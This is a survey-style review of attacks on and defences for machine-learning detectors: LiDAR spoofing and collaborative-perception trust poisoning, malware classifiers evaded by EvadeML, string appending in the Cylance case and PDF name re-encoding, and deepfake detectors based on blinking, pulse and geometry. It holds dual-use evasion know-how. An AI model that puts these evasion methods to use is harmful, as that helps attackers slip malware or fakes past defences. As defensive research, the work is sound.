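If a scanner is 1.8 metres above the road, a box 0.9 metres high and 10 metres away hides the next 10 metres of road, and a car 1.5 metres high at the same distance hides the next 50 metres. A fake car made of scattered points doesn't block the scanner's beams, so the scanner still picks up the road where the shadow should be. An occlusion check looks for beams that seem to have passed through the object, and a shadow check looks for points in the area it should hide. The same geometry can help detect an attack that removes a real car's points, because the road behind the car may still be missing from the scan even though no object appears in front of it.

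These checks depend on the attacker being unable to create a convincing shadow, but not on how the object detector works or how the attacker arranges the false points. That assumption was reasonable when spoofing equipment could produce only a few points, but it rests on a limit of the equipment, not a law of physics. Equipment that can also suppress the real points behind a fake car could make the scan consistent.

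Newer scanners have made spoofing harder in other ways. Some vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it hard for an attacker to time a false pulse so that it appears at a chosen distance. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures. They conclude that attackers still find it difficult to place a fake object within 5 metres of a car with a modern scanner and a robust detector. Faking a moving object further away seems more practical. The car's software may track the object, predict that it will cut in, and brake hard, even though it never comes close.

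A shadow check also can't detect an attack that uses a real object, because a solid object shaped to confuse the object detector casts a genuine shadow. Some ordinary things break the rule, too. Laser beams can pass through car windows, and a dark or wet surface may reflect so little light that it looks like a shadow. An engineer therefore has to allow some points behind an object and some unexplained gaps, and an attacker can try to stay within that allowance.

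### How much harm a false reading can do

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted errors directly into the detector's output in a driving simulator to find out what happens when false detections get past such checks. The simulated car had automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. They report no collisions in 720 runs without inserted errors. When the car ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

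Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. In 72.6% of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so requiring an obstacle to persist for that long before the car brakes would have prevented most of them. This would also delay braking for real obstacles, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres during the delay. An attacker could also learn to sustain the phantom for longer. These figures measure how the controllers respond to errors, but not how often a real attacker could cause them.

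Comparing several sensors can stop some errors before they affect braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that a false reading causes harm only if it gets through this comparison and the later stages of tracking, prediction and planning. Many attacks that succeed against one sensor in a laboratory may therefore fail against a whole car. But combining sensors does not guarantee safety. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) falsified the GPS signal to attack a positioning system that combined GPS with other sensors. Their method for choosing the attack's settings had an average success rate of over 80%.

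In *SoK*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the physical weaknesses of sensors and found that neither feedback control, combining sensors nor intelligent perception fully protects a system. Bulusu likewise argues that no single mechanism is enough. The reviews suggest that physical checks make attacks harder and limit the damage, but that a car still needs a safe response when its sensors are wrong.

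### When the check blames an honest car

Cars can also compare sensor data with each other. In collaborative perception, each car shares what it detects, which lets the others detect objects around corners and behind trucks. An attacker could make a car report objects that don't exist, so many systems look for disagreements and give less weight to data from any car that conflicts with the rest. This check relies on all the cars observing the same street, but they may still detect different objects because a laser scan depends on the viewing angle.

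Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, used this difference to build an attack called TrustFlip. The attacker places a real object on the road that a car directly behind it tends to miss but that other cars tend to detect. Every car accurately reports what it detects, but the report from the car behind conflicts with the others, so the defence treats that car as malicious. The attacker does not need to break into a car or send a false message, but preparing the object requires detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence.

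The table shows results on 430 simulated driving scenes for one type of object, a car with an altered rear. MATE updates its trust in each car over ten frames. MADE looks for suspicious detections and for shared data that differ from a reconstruction based on the receiving car's own data. LUCIA gives less weight to cars whose data differ from the others'. Average precision measures how well the combined system finds objects without adding false ones.

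| Defence and perception model | Honest car flagged, no attack | Honest car flagged, attack | Honest car flagged, attack with proposed fix | Loss of average precision under attack, without fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars | 12.93% | 87.76% | 28.57% | 4.2 points |
| MATE, PIXOR | 19.73% | 42.86% | 22.45% | 3.7 points |
| MADE, Attentive Fusion | 9.89% | 52.14% | 9.17% | 5.8 points |
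| LUCIA, Attentive Fusion | 31.74% | 32.90% | 9.64% | 6.0 points |

The attack clearly worked against MATE and MADE. But the largest loss of precision, which Liu, Wang and colleagues give as their main result, occurred with LUCIA, where the attack hardly changed how often the defence flagged the honest car. Most of that loss probably came from the altered object itself, which the other cars also detected less often than a normal car. Even without an altered object, excluding the targeted car's data from every frame reduced average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception model.

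The researchers also built full-size versions of two other objects and scanned them on a closed road. Both produced the intended difference between the rear and side views, though nothing was moving. The researchers tested the defences on simulated scenes and on recorded scans to which they had added the object.

Making the defences less sensitive would reduce the problem, but they could then miss more attacks. Another defence, ROBOSAC, compares everything that the cars detect in a scene, so a disagreement about one object seldom changes its decision. It may therefore miss a car that reports a single fake object or hides a real one.

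With the proposed fix, TrustReflect, each car runs the same check on its own data and marks doubtful regions, which the other cars ignore when they calculate trust. Against MATE with PointPillars, even with the fix, the honest car's risk of being flagged was more than twice as high as without an attack or fix. The tests used the same objects with and without the fix, so TrustReflect was not tested against an object designed to defeat it. A dishonest car could also mark a region as doubtful to avoid blame for leaving out a real object there.

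*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a car can trust even its own view. Its defence compares each frame with the previous one, because street scenes change little in a fraction of a second. The similarity score is the number of matched objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both frames. It averaged about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under the attacks tested.

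To find the dishonest cars, the program randomly divides all the cars into two groups in each frame and checks each group's combined detections. If k cars are dishonest, a group contains only honest cars with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so if a quarter of the checks pass, for example, there are probably two dishonest cars. The program then marks as suspect the cars whose groups pass least often. This method restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

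The method assumes that the first frame is correct, and it works best against attacks that change much of the scene at once. If an attacker hides one object out of ten, the similarity is still 9/10, which is above the average in normal driving. The next frame is then compared with a scene that already lacks the hidden object. Chen and colleagues' consistency score for two networks also changes little when a single object is hidden.

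## Malware features the attacker cannot afford to change

Malware authors can rewrite almost any part of a file as long as it still does harm. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested how much a detector gains from conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. They compared detectors that use only conserved features, detectors that learn from attacks, and detectors that combine the two approaches.

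The files were PDFs, which can contain small programs written in JavaScript. A PDF consists of objects arranged roughly like a tree, and the chain of names leading to an object is its structural path. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. One detector, SL2013, checks which of 6,087 common paths a file contains. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961. A third detector, PDFRate, uses 135 features that describe the file's content, such as how often certain keywords occur. The researchers also made a simplified version, PDFRate-B, that records only whether each feature is zero.

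### Breaking files to find what they need

To find the conserved features, a program deletes the objects in a malicious file one at a time. After each deletion, it runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does. If the file still behaves maliciously, the attacker did not need that object. If the malicious behaviour stops, the program puts a harmless object from another document in the same place and runs the file again. The object's path, meaning its place in the file's structure, is conserved for that file only if both edits stop the malicious behaviour.

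Malicious files work in different ways, so the program then combines the results from many files. It drops a path if at least three times as many files can work without it as need it. For example, it drops a path that 10 files need if 30 or more others can work without it.

Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features survive this process, along with 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of PDFRate-B's 135. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, are ordinary parts of a document that the script needs in order to run.

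Statistical methods of choosing features miss most of the conserved ones. Tong and colleagues tried L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of a detector's weights and so reduces most of them to zero. When they tuned it to keep eight features for SL2013, only three of those were conserved. It had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features. The method selects features that help separate malicious files from harmless ones in the training data, and /Pages doesn't help because harmless documents have it too. A missing author name is a better clue because many attackers don't fill one in, but they could easily start.

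### Holding features fixed during training

The main attack in these experiments was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files. It keeps a population of 48 variants, runs each one in the sandbox to check that it is still harmful, and scores it with the detector. It then makes new variants from the best ones, for up to 20 generations.

A defender can retrain a detector on EvadeML's output, but running so many files takes time. The usual shortcut is to simulate an attacker who edits the list of features directly. Starting from a malicious file with features x_M, the simulated attacker looks for the list x that minimises

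f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²,

where f(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look malicious, and λ is the price of a change. With yes-or-no features and λ = 0.005, changing 20 features costs 0.1. The defender adds the successful disguises to the training data with the label "malicious", retrains the detector, and repeats the process.

The simulated attacker may delete the very script that does the harm. The detector then learns to call a file malicious even though nothing harmful is left in it. To prevent this, Tong and colleagues added one constraint:

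xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

The detector still uses all its features. The invariant only limits which attacks it trains on.

The table shows robust accuracy against EvadeML, measured as the share of 100 malicious test files that the attack failed to disguise.

| Retraining | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks, all features free to change | 62% | 70% |
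| Simulated attacks, JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Simulated attacks, all conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML's own attacks | 96% | 98% |

Fixing the conserved features closed most of the gap between simulated and real attacks for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. It also reduced the harm to ordinary performance. Without attacks, SL2013's AUC was above 99.9% when the conserved features were fixed and just over 99% when they were not.

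The results depend heavily on which features the defender fixes. Fixing only the JavaScript features, as an expert might, worked better for SL2013 than fixing the full set. For Hidost it worked much worse than fixing the full set, and worse even than fixing nothing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this point is mixed. An engineer could not have predicted from the list of features which choice would work, so a plausible invariant still needs testing on the particular detector.

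Some detectors did not need the constraint. Retraining on simulated attacks that could change every feature raised the original PDFRate's robustness from 2% to 100%. To the researchers' surprise, PDFRate-B resisted every EvadeML attack without retraining.

### Attacks that the detectors had not trained on

Retraining on EvadeML failed badly against other attacks, although it looks like the best defence for SL2013 in the table. MalGAN uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add to a malicious file. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML fell to 0% against MalGAN, while those trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. EvadeML can also insert content, so the detectors trained on it had already encountered this kind of change. They seem to have learned patterns specific to one attack program.

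An SL2013 detector that used only its eight conserved features blocked every EvadeML attack, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of the malicious ones and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 documents were malicious, it would catch about 89 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. A detector that only checked for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-alarm rate, so the other features added little.

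The conserved features also failed when the feature-extraction software could not read them. The PDF format allows the characters of an entry name to be written as numerical codes, so that /JS becomes /#4a#53. A PDF reader treats the two forms as the same, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features did not decode the numerical codes. Tong and colleagues re-encoded seven important names inside the malicious files, and a PDFRate-B detector that used only conserved features fell to 0%. The invariant still held because the script was still in the file, but the auxiliary step that extracts the features failed to read it.

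The detector that combined conserved features with retraining kept 98% robust accuracy under this attack, while the version retrained on simulated attacks without any fixed features kept 100%. The protection therefore came from learned robustness, with the detector using other features when the conserved ones disappeared.

Another attack, Reverse Mimicry, inserts a malicious script into a harmless document and can place it under an unusual path that SL2013 and Hidost do not check. The attack defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML and some of those that used only conserved features. For Hidost, the combined detector did nearly 20 points better than the one that used only conserved features, but it was still vulnerable. Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors of this type may be inherently hard to protect, because training can't help with a path that the detector never checks.

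### Rules learned from examples

The sandbox method tests one feature at a time, but some invariants are relationships between features. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) learns such rules from records of network traffic and phishing websites. The method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a training example breaks.

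Suppose the records describe the protocol that carries a connection, TCP or UDP, and the service that uses it. The training data contain SSH (remote login) over TCP, NTP (clock setting) over UDP, and DNS (address lookup) over both. Two of the rules that survive are:

- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

An attack that changes a record to NTP over TCP breaks the second rule, so a system could discard it without running the classifier.

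Up to 82% of the examples produced by standard attacks broke the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair these examples by changing a few more features, and counted each one they could not repair as a success for the defence. Enforcing the rules this way raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

If the method considers every possible rule, the surviving rules accept only the training examples, which would block nearly all attacks but also every new legitimate connection. The researchers instead used the most permissive rules, which favours the attacker and makes their result more convincing. The method also assumes that the training data contain no errors. A single false record of NTP over TCP, whether accidental or inserted by an attacker, would permanently delete the second rule.

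*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, reached a less hopeful conclusion. Its attack was limited to changes that obeyed simpler rules of this kind, and it still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attempts worked. The results probably differ in part because the later study mostly repaired examples after an ordinary attack had produced them, while the earlier attack followed the rules from the start. An adaptive attacker would do the same, so the 82% figure mainly applies to attackers who don't know or don't care about the rules.

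A defender can also train a separate model to recognise attacked inputs, but this seems to offer little protection against a good attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) reports an attack on yes-or-no features that beat four such defences more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changes, and every time with 20. Adversarially trained detectors resisted the attack better when the attacker could make only a few changes.

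### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Deleting part of a malicious program may break it, so many attacks only add harmless content. A monotonic classifier makes such additions useless. If x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x, the classifier satisfies

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where a higher f means more suspicious. An attacker who can only raise features can therefore never make a detected file look safe.

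Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points if a program injects code into another program, subtracts 0.1 for each familiar harmless string, and flags any file that scores above 1. An attacker can add 25 such strings to reduce the score to 0.5. A monotonic detector cannot subtract points for added content, so the score stays at 3 or more.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied this idea to Windows programs. They examined 13 categories of features by hand to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature. An attacker can easily make a program open extra files, but the program may need the ones it already opens, so they kept features such as "opens at least 32 files". They coded a missing digital signature as 1 and a valid one as 0, because an attacker can easily remove a trusted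 company's signature but would find it hard to obtain one. They dropped internet addresses, which an attacker can change at will. About half of the original 200,000 features remained.

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For the main comparison, the researchers chose five dates, trained the detectors on scans made before each date and tested them on scans made just after it. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

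A hybrid that flags a file if either detector does so recovered most of the loss. It caught 73% of malware at about the same false-positive rate, and the monotonic part alone accounted for 56%. If a share q of malware authors adapt their files, and this always defeats the ordinary detector but never the monotonic one, the hybrid catches

73(1 − q) + 56q per cent.

The hybrid is better than the ordinary detector when q is above about 3%, and better than the purely monotonic one when q is below about 65%. It is probably the best choice for an operator who does not know how many attackers will adapt.

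The guarantee depends on the researchers' judgements about which features are easy for an attacker to change. Incer and colleagues accept, for example, that an attacker could probably avoid importing a particular software library by getting the same function another way. They expect this to take more work, but they did not measure how much.

### The Cylance exemption

In 2019, an antivirus product from the security company Cylance failed in the way that monotonic classifiers prevent (Skylight Cyber, 2019, *Cylance, I Kill You!*). The product's neural network used 7,000 features to give each program a score from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. A separate list of a few dozen kinds of program could override the network if a file closely resembled one of them. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance's engineers had added the list to correct the network's mistakes quickly.

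The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the trusted programs on the list, but decided that this was unlikely to work because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. But one entry on the list was named after an online game. They suspected that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept this game, which might have made the network give too much weight to the game's contents as a sign that a file was safe.

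They bought the game, extracted the text strings from its main program and appended them to a hacking tool called Mimikatz. The tool's score rose from −852 to +999. The same method worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. It needed only 60 kilobytes of strings, which an attacker could add without understanding the malware.

The hand-written exemption gave the researchers a clue to a weakness in the learned model, but it did not let these files through by itself, because they did not match it. The CERT Coordination Center (2019), in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, likewise treated the failure as an example of a common weakness in machine learning. It put the reported success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance also disputed Skylight Cyber's description of the method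 as a "universal bypass", according to the trade publication SC Media.

Cylance responded by adding checks for tampering, making the model detect when some features had too much influence, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features.

An exemption for trusted software also conflicts with monotonicity, because it lets a file look safer by gaining the right features. The exemption is safe only if attackers cannot acquire those features. Attackers can sometimes acquire even a valid digital signature. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real businesses to obtain signing certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried a signature of this kind. Under Incer and colleagues' stricter rule, a signer is trusted only if it is well known and has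 at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. That would exclude a newly invented company, but not an attacker who had stolen a trusted signer's key.

Microsoft began using monotonic models in its antivirus service in late 2018. These models ignore signatures and all other signs that a file is harmless. They detect less malware overall, so they run alongside ordinary models. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that the other models miss. This is good evidence that the approach is useful outside the laboratory, although Microsoft does not report how many false alarms the models raise.

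### Reducing the price of monotonicity

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one. The difficulty is finding suitable features that support accurate detection, and some common ones do not qualify. For example, if 10% of a program's instructions are suspicious, an attacker can reduce the share to 5% by doubling the program's length with harmless instructions. This does not change the number of suspicious instructions.

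Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, designed a monotonic detector for Android apps called MalSets. It describes an app by its set S of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A neural network gives each string s a value φⱼ(s) for each of several learned properties j. The detector keeps only the highest value of each property and combines them with weights that cannot be negative:

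score(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · max_{s ∈ S} φⱼ(s), with wⱼ ≥ 0.

Many earlier detectors add up the values instead. If one suspicious string has a value of 0.9 and an attacker adds five harmless ones with values of −0.2 each, the sum falls to −0.1, but the maximum is still 0.9.

MalSets can also use strings that were not in its training data, because a general language encoder converts any text into numbers. Detectors with a fixed list of strings ignore new ones, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year.

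The researchers tested the detectors on apps from Google Play and retrained them every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The strongest attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. "Evaded" is the share of detected malware that the attacker managed to disguise.

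| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, no attacked apps in training | F1 under attack, attacked apps in training | Evaded, attacked apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotonic constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |
| MonoGBT, the best earlier monotonic detector | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |

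The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly measures how much the guarantee reduces performance. MalSets loses nearly ten points of F1 when nobody attacks, but it is far more accurate than MonoGBT.

Learned robustness comes close to matching the monotonic constraint once attacked apps enter the training data. The unconstrained version of MalSets then scores only 1.7 points lower than the monotonic one, even though the attacker modifies every malicious app. The gap is larger against an attacker who accounts for the monthly labelling. Human analysts label the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence, so this attacker keeps adding code until the detector classifies the app as harmless with high confidence. The unconstrained version's F1 then falls to 30.3%, while MalSets stays at 38.4%.

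MalSets has no guarantee against an attacker who removes or hides suspicious strings, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can do this. For example, re-encoding the PDF name /JS as /#4a#53 removes a familiar string from the extracted features and adds an unfamiliar one, so even a monotonic detector may give the file a lower score.

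## Physical and biological cues for spotting faked video

Many detectors of deepfakes (videos in which a neural network has generated or replaced a person's face) look for a property that real faces have and fakes lack. They depend on two claims, that real videos always show the property and that fake videos never do. The first can rest on biology or physics, but the second only describes the generators that existed when the researchers ran their tests. A faked video doesn't have to contain any particular mistake, unlike a malicious file, which has to contain the code that does the harm.

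Suppose a detector flags every video in which the property is missing. Let m be the share of real videos in which it is missing, and h the share of fakes that have it. The detector wrongly flags a share m of real videos and catches a share 1 − h of fakes, so a flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake by

(1 − h) / m.

If m is 2% and h is 5%, this factor is 47.5, and when half of all videos are fake, a flagged video has a 98% chance of being fake. If a better generator raises h to 98%, the factor falls to 1 and a flag no longer helps distinguish fake videos from real ones, even though real videos have the property as often as before.

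### Blinking

Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, noticed that the face swaps of early 2018 hardly blinked, although people at rest blink about 17 times a minute. The generators had been trained on published photographs, which rarely show people with closed eyes.

Their program finds the face in each frame, turns it to a standard position and crops the image around the eyes. A neural network with a memory of earlier frames classifies each eye as open or closed. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on this task, compared with 0.79 for a simple ratio of the eye's height to its width. That score doesn't measure how well the program spots fakes, for which Lyu gave a detection rate of over 95% in an article for general readers.

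Real people don't always blink in short clips. If blinks came at random 17 times a minute, 18% of real six-second clips would contain none, but only 0.02% of 30-second clips. People blink less when they read, about 4.5 times a minute ("second" in the paper, evidently a slip). At that rate, about one in ten 30-second clips would contain no blink. Li and colleagues point out that politicians are probably often reading when filmed.

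The claim about fakes failed much faster. When the paper appeared, Gizmodo noted that another system, Deep Video Portraits, could already transfer an actor's blinks to the person in a video. A few weeks after the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to fakes that blinked more normally, according to Brandknew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos—for Now*, a reprint of a Wired article. Lyu had warned that fakers could add blinking by training on pictures with closed eyes or on video. Ukraine's President Zelensky blinks even in the crude 2022 fake that shows him telling his troops to surrender, as Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video* points out.

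### How a video reveals a pulse

A pulse seemed harder to fake, because nobody can see it in an ordinary video. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin very slightly. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers this change from the recording. A program averages the red, green and blue values over a patch of skin in each frame, and divides each colour by its own average over time. One common method then computes

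X = 3R − 2G
Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B
S = X − αY,

where α is the standard deviation of X over time divided by that of Y. If α is 1 and a lamp brightens all three colours by 0.01, X and Y both rise by 0.01 and S stays the same. If a heartbeat lowers only green, by 0.005, X rises by 0.01 and Y falls by 0.005, so S rises by 0.015. The formula therefore suppresses changes in lighting and keeps the pulse.

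*FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) relies on the idea that one heart pumps blood through the whole face, so the pulse signals from different patches of real skin should agree. The detector divides the middle of the face into 32 patches and extracts a signal from each over segments of 128 frames, about four seconds of video. For each segment, it arranges the signals and their frequency spectra into a single image, which a small neural network classifies as real or fake. It then combines the results from all the segments of a video.

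FakeCatcher's accuracy was 96% on FaceForensics, 94.65% on its successor FaceForensics++, 91.50% on the celebrity collection Celeb-DF, and 91.07% on 142 videos the researchers gathered online. The researchers also tested it on each of the four FaceForensics++ generators after leaving that generator out of training. Accuracy was above 93% for three generators and 81.25% for the fourth.

On Celeb-DF, the detector caught 99.41% of fakes but accepted only 76.4% of real videos. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, it would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,300 real ones. The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* describes the same pattern in a small 2023 trial, where the system missed only one fake but flagged several real clips. Every living person has a pulse, but pixelation, movement or poor lighting can hide it from the camera, so the first claim is weaker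 for videos than for faces.

### A heartbeat from the driving video

A face swap starts with real footage of another person, called the driving video, and keeps that person's movements and expressions. Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, tested whether the swap also keeps that person's pulse. They filmed twelve people in a studio and recorded the heartbeat of some with medical sensors. They made 858 fakes with networks trained on pairs of these people, and 32 more with a public tool, DeepFaceLive.

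To measure the pulse, their program aligned every frame to a reference face and extracted the colour signal over ten-second windows. It also subtracted the frequencies present in the background, so that camera noise would not register as a heartbeat. The average error in heart rate was 1.80 beats a minute for genuine videos. For fakes, compared with the heart rate of the person in the driving video, it was 1.85 for the researchers' own and 3.24 for those from DeepFaceLive. Changes in heart rate also carried over, with a median correlation between fake and driving video of 0.55 for the researchers' fakes and 0.89 for those from DeepFaceLive.

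This is strong evidence that a fake can have a plausible heartbeat, so a detector can't rely on merely finding one. It is less direct evidence against FakeCatcher, which compares patches of the face. Seibold and colleagues suggest looking at where and how strongly blood flows across the face, since a swap may carry over the overall rhythm but not the local pattern. In a preliminary test on part of their data, a network trained on maps of this blood flow reached an AUC of 87.4%. They expect that attackers may learn to imitate the local pattern too.

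### What the pulse detectors were measuring

Some fakes are made by talking-face generators, which animate a single photograph to match recorded speech, so there is no driving video from which the fake could inherit a pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) argued in *PulseGuard* that pulse signals should therefore be well suited to detecting these fakes. Their later paper, *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), tested what pulse-based detectors respond to, using the S signal from the formula above and a small neural network.

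| Signal from real and talking-face videos | AUC |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.998 |
| Background only | 0.998 |
| Whole picture, without finding a face | 0.999 |
| Face, frames in random order | 0.521 |
| Face, heart-rate frequencies only (0.7–4 Hz) | 0.943 |
| Face, higher frequencies only (4–12 Hz) | 0.992 |
| Face, using a specialised pulse reader | 0.869 |

The background worked as well as the face for detecting fakes, even though it has no pulse. Ciftci and colleagues had skipped this control because "there is no biological signal in the background". One of their own results also suggested that something other than a pulse was helping to identify the fakes. When the task was to pick out the fake in a pair of videos, frequencies above 280 beats a minute gave 94.92% accuracy, while a band of normal heart rates gave 88.51%.

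The useful signal was apparently a faint flicker in colour from one frame to the next. When Harraq and Aldwairi added an artificial pulse to the signals from fakes, the detector still accepted only 2.5% of them as real, compared with 2.0% before. When they instead filtered out everything above 8 Hz, it accepted 97% of the fakes. They also regenerated 199 real videos. Copies made by animating a face from the first frame alone could be distinguished from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931, but rebuilding each frame from itself gave only 0.582. The flicker seems to arise when a generator makes a whole sequence from one still picture. A faker could try to smooth it away, although the researchers filtered only the extracted signal, not the video itself.

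The detectors had also learned to distinguish videos by their source. After training on an extended version of Celeb-DF, they labelled over 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. These were simplified detectors, not the published systems. DeepFakesON-Phys, the only published system that Harraq and Aldwairi could run, reached an AUC of 0.575 on talking faces, whereas its developers had reported 0.999 on Celeb-DF.

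The pulse may still help expose fakes in compressed video. In *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) found that heart-rate frequencies contributed significantly to detection in compressed videos, although cardiac information seemed to matter little in uncompressed ones.

### Shadows, vanishing points and reflections

Geometry offers cues that apply to any scene, with or without a face. If a straight line in the world has direction (p, q, r), with r pointing away from the camera, its image approaches the point

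( f·p/r, f·q/r ),

where f is the focal length. The line's starting position does not appear in the formula, so all lines with the same direction head for the same vanishing point. Mirrors and shadows allow similar tests. The lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they share a vanishing point too. The lines that join the points of a shadow to the points that cast it all pass through the lamp, so they also meet at one point in the picture. Real photographs can still fail these tests because of curved mirrors, several lamps or a lens that bends straight lines.

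In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues trained three classifiers that received no pixels. One received line segments, another received outlines of objects and shadows, and the third received estimates of perspective. The researchers tested these classifiers on pictures that a pixel-based classifier had got wrong or could not decide on. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, depending on the cue and the scene.

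The classifiers learned from examples instead of checking the laws, so they may have relied on other differences, such as how many lines a typical generated room contains. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) lists a similar risk for each kind of violation in its test set. For example, if someone edits out a shadow to make a picture physically impossible, a model may learn to spot the smoothed patch instead of the missing shadow.

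Newer generators still make geometric mistakes. *ControlVP* (2025) shows generated buildings whose parallel edges don't converge on a single vanishing point, and *Fill My Mirror* (2026) describes mirrors as a persistent failure in both images and video. But the mistakes are no longer universal. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026) asks for a street scene that shows only the front half of a bicycle, with a puddle reflecting the whole bicycle and its rider. GPT-Image-2 failed and Seedream got it right. A single prompt is weak evidence of how often either model makes such mistakes, but it shows that a current generator can produce a correct reflection.

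Writing a rule down can also help generators satisfy it. *ControlVP* turns the vanishing-point rule into a training loss that aligns the edges of buildings with vanishing points. *GenShield* (2026) gives a model a checklist of shadows, reflections and vanishing points, in a system that both detects generated images and corrects their flaws. Ciftci and colleagues expected the same to happen with the pulse. They proposed training a generator against their own signal, and wrote that this "puts an expiration date on this work". The main obstacle was that training would require a version of the signal processing with usable gradients.

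### Generators that the detector has not met

Detectors that learn their own cues usually do better on unfamiliar generators than detectors built on hand-picked ones. In the most direct comparison, Harraq and Aldwairi left out one generator at a time and tested on people who did not appear in training. A detector that used the pulse and the frequency content of the lips had an average AUC of 0.634. A small classifier on top of the image encoder CLIP reached 0.947, and adding the pulse and lip cues lowered this to 0.929.

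Benchmarks of fully generated video vary much more:

- *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4% accuracy for its learned detector on unseen generators. D3, which measures how abruptly motion changes and needs no training on fakes, scored about 51% on an easier set.
- *VidGuard-R1* (2025) reports over 80% on every unseen generator it tried, including 102 of 110 videos from Sora.
- *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) uses adversarial training to discourage reliance on the quirks of one generator. Across 29 unseen sources, its lowest accuracy was 75.17%, about six points above the best rival's.
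- *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested two general video classifiers mainly on commercial generators, and their average AUCs were 52% and 56%, close to guessing.

Part of the spread probably comes from how closely the unseen generators resemble those in the training set, since some of the 29 sources belong to the same model families. *RobustSora* (2025) adds that commercial generators now embed watermarks by default, which may inflate scores if a detector learns to recognise them. The CLIP detector also shared the pulse detectors' most serious fault, labelling real videos as fake. After training on talking faces, it did this to 86% of the real FaceForensics++ videos.

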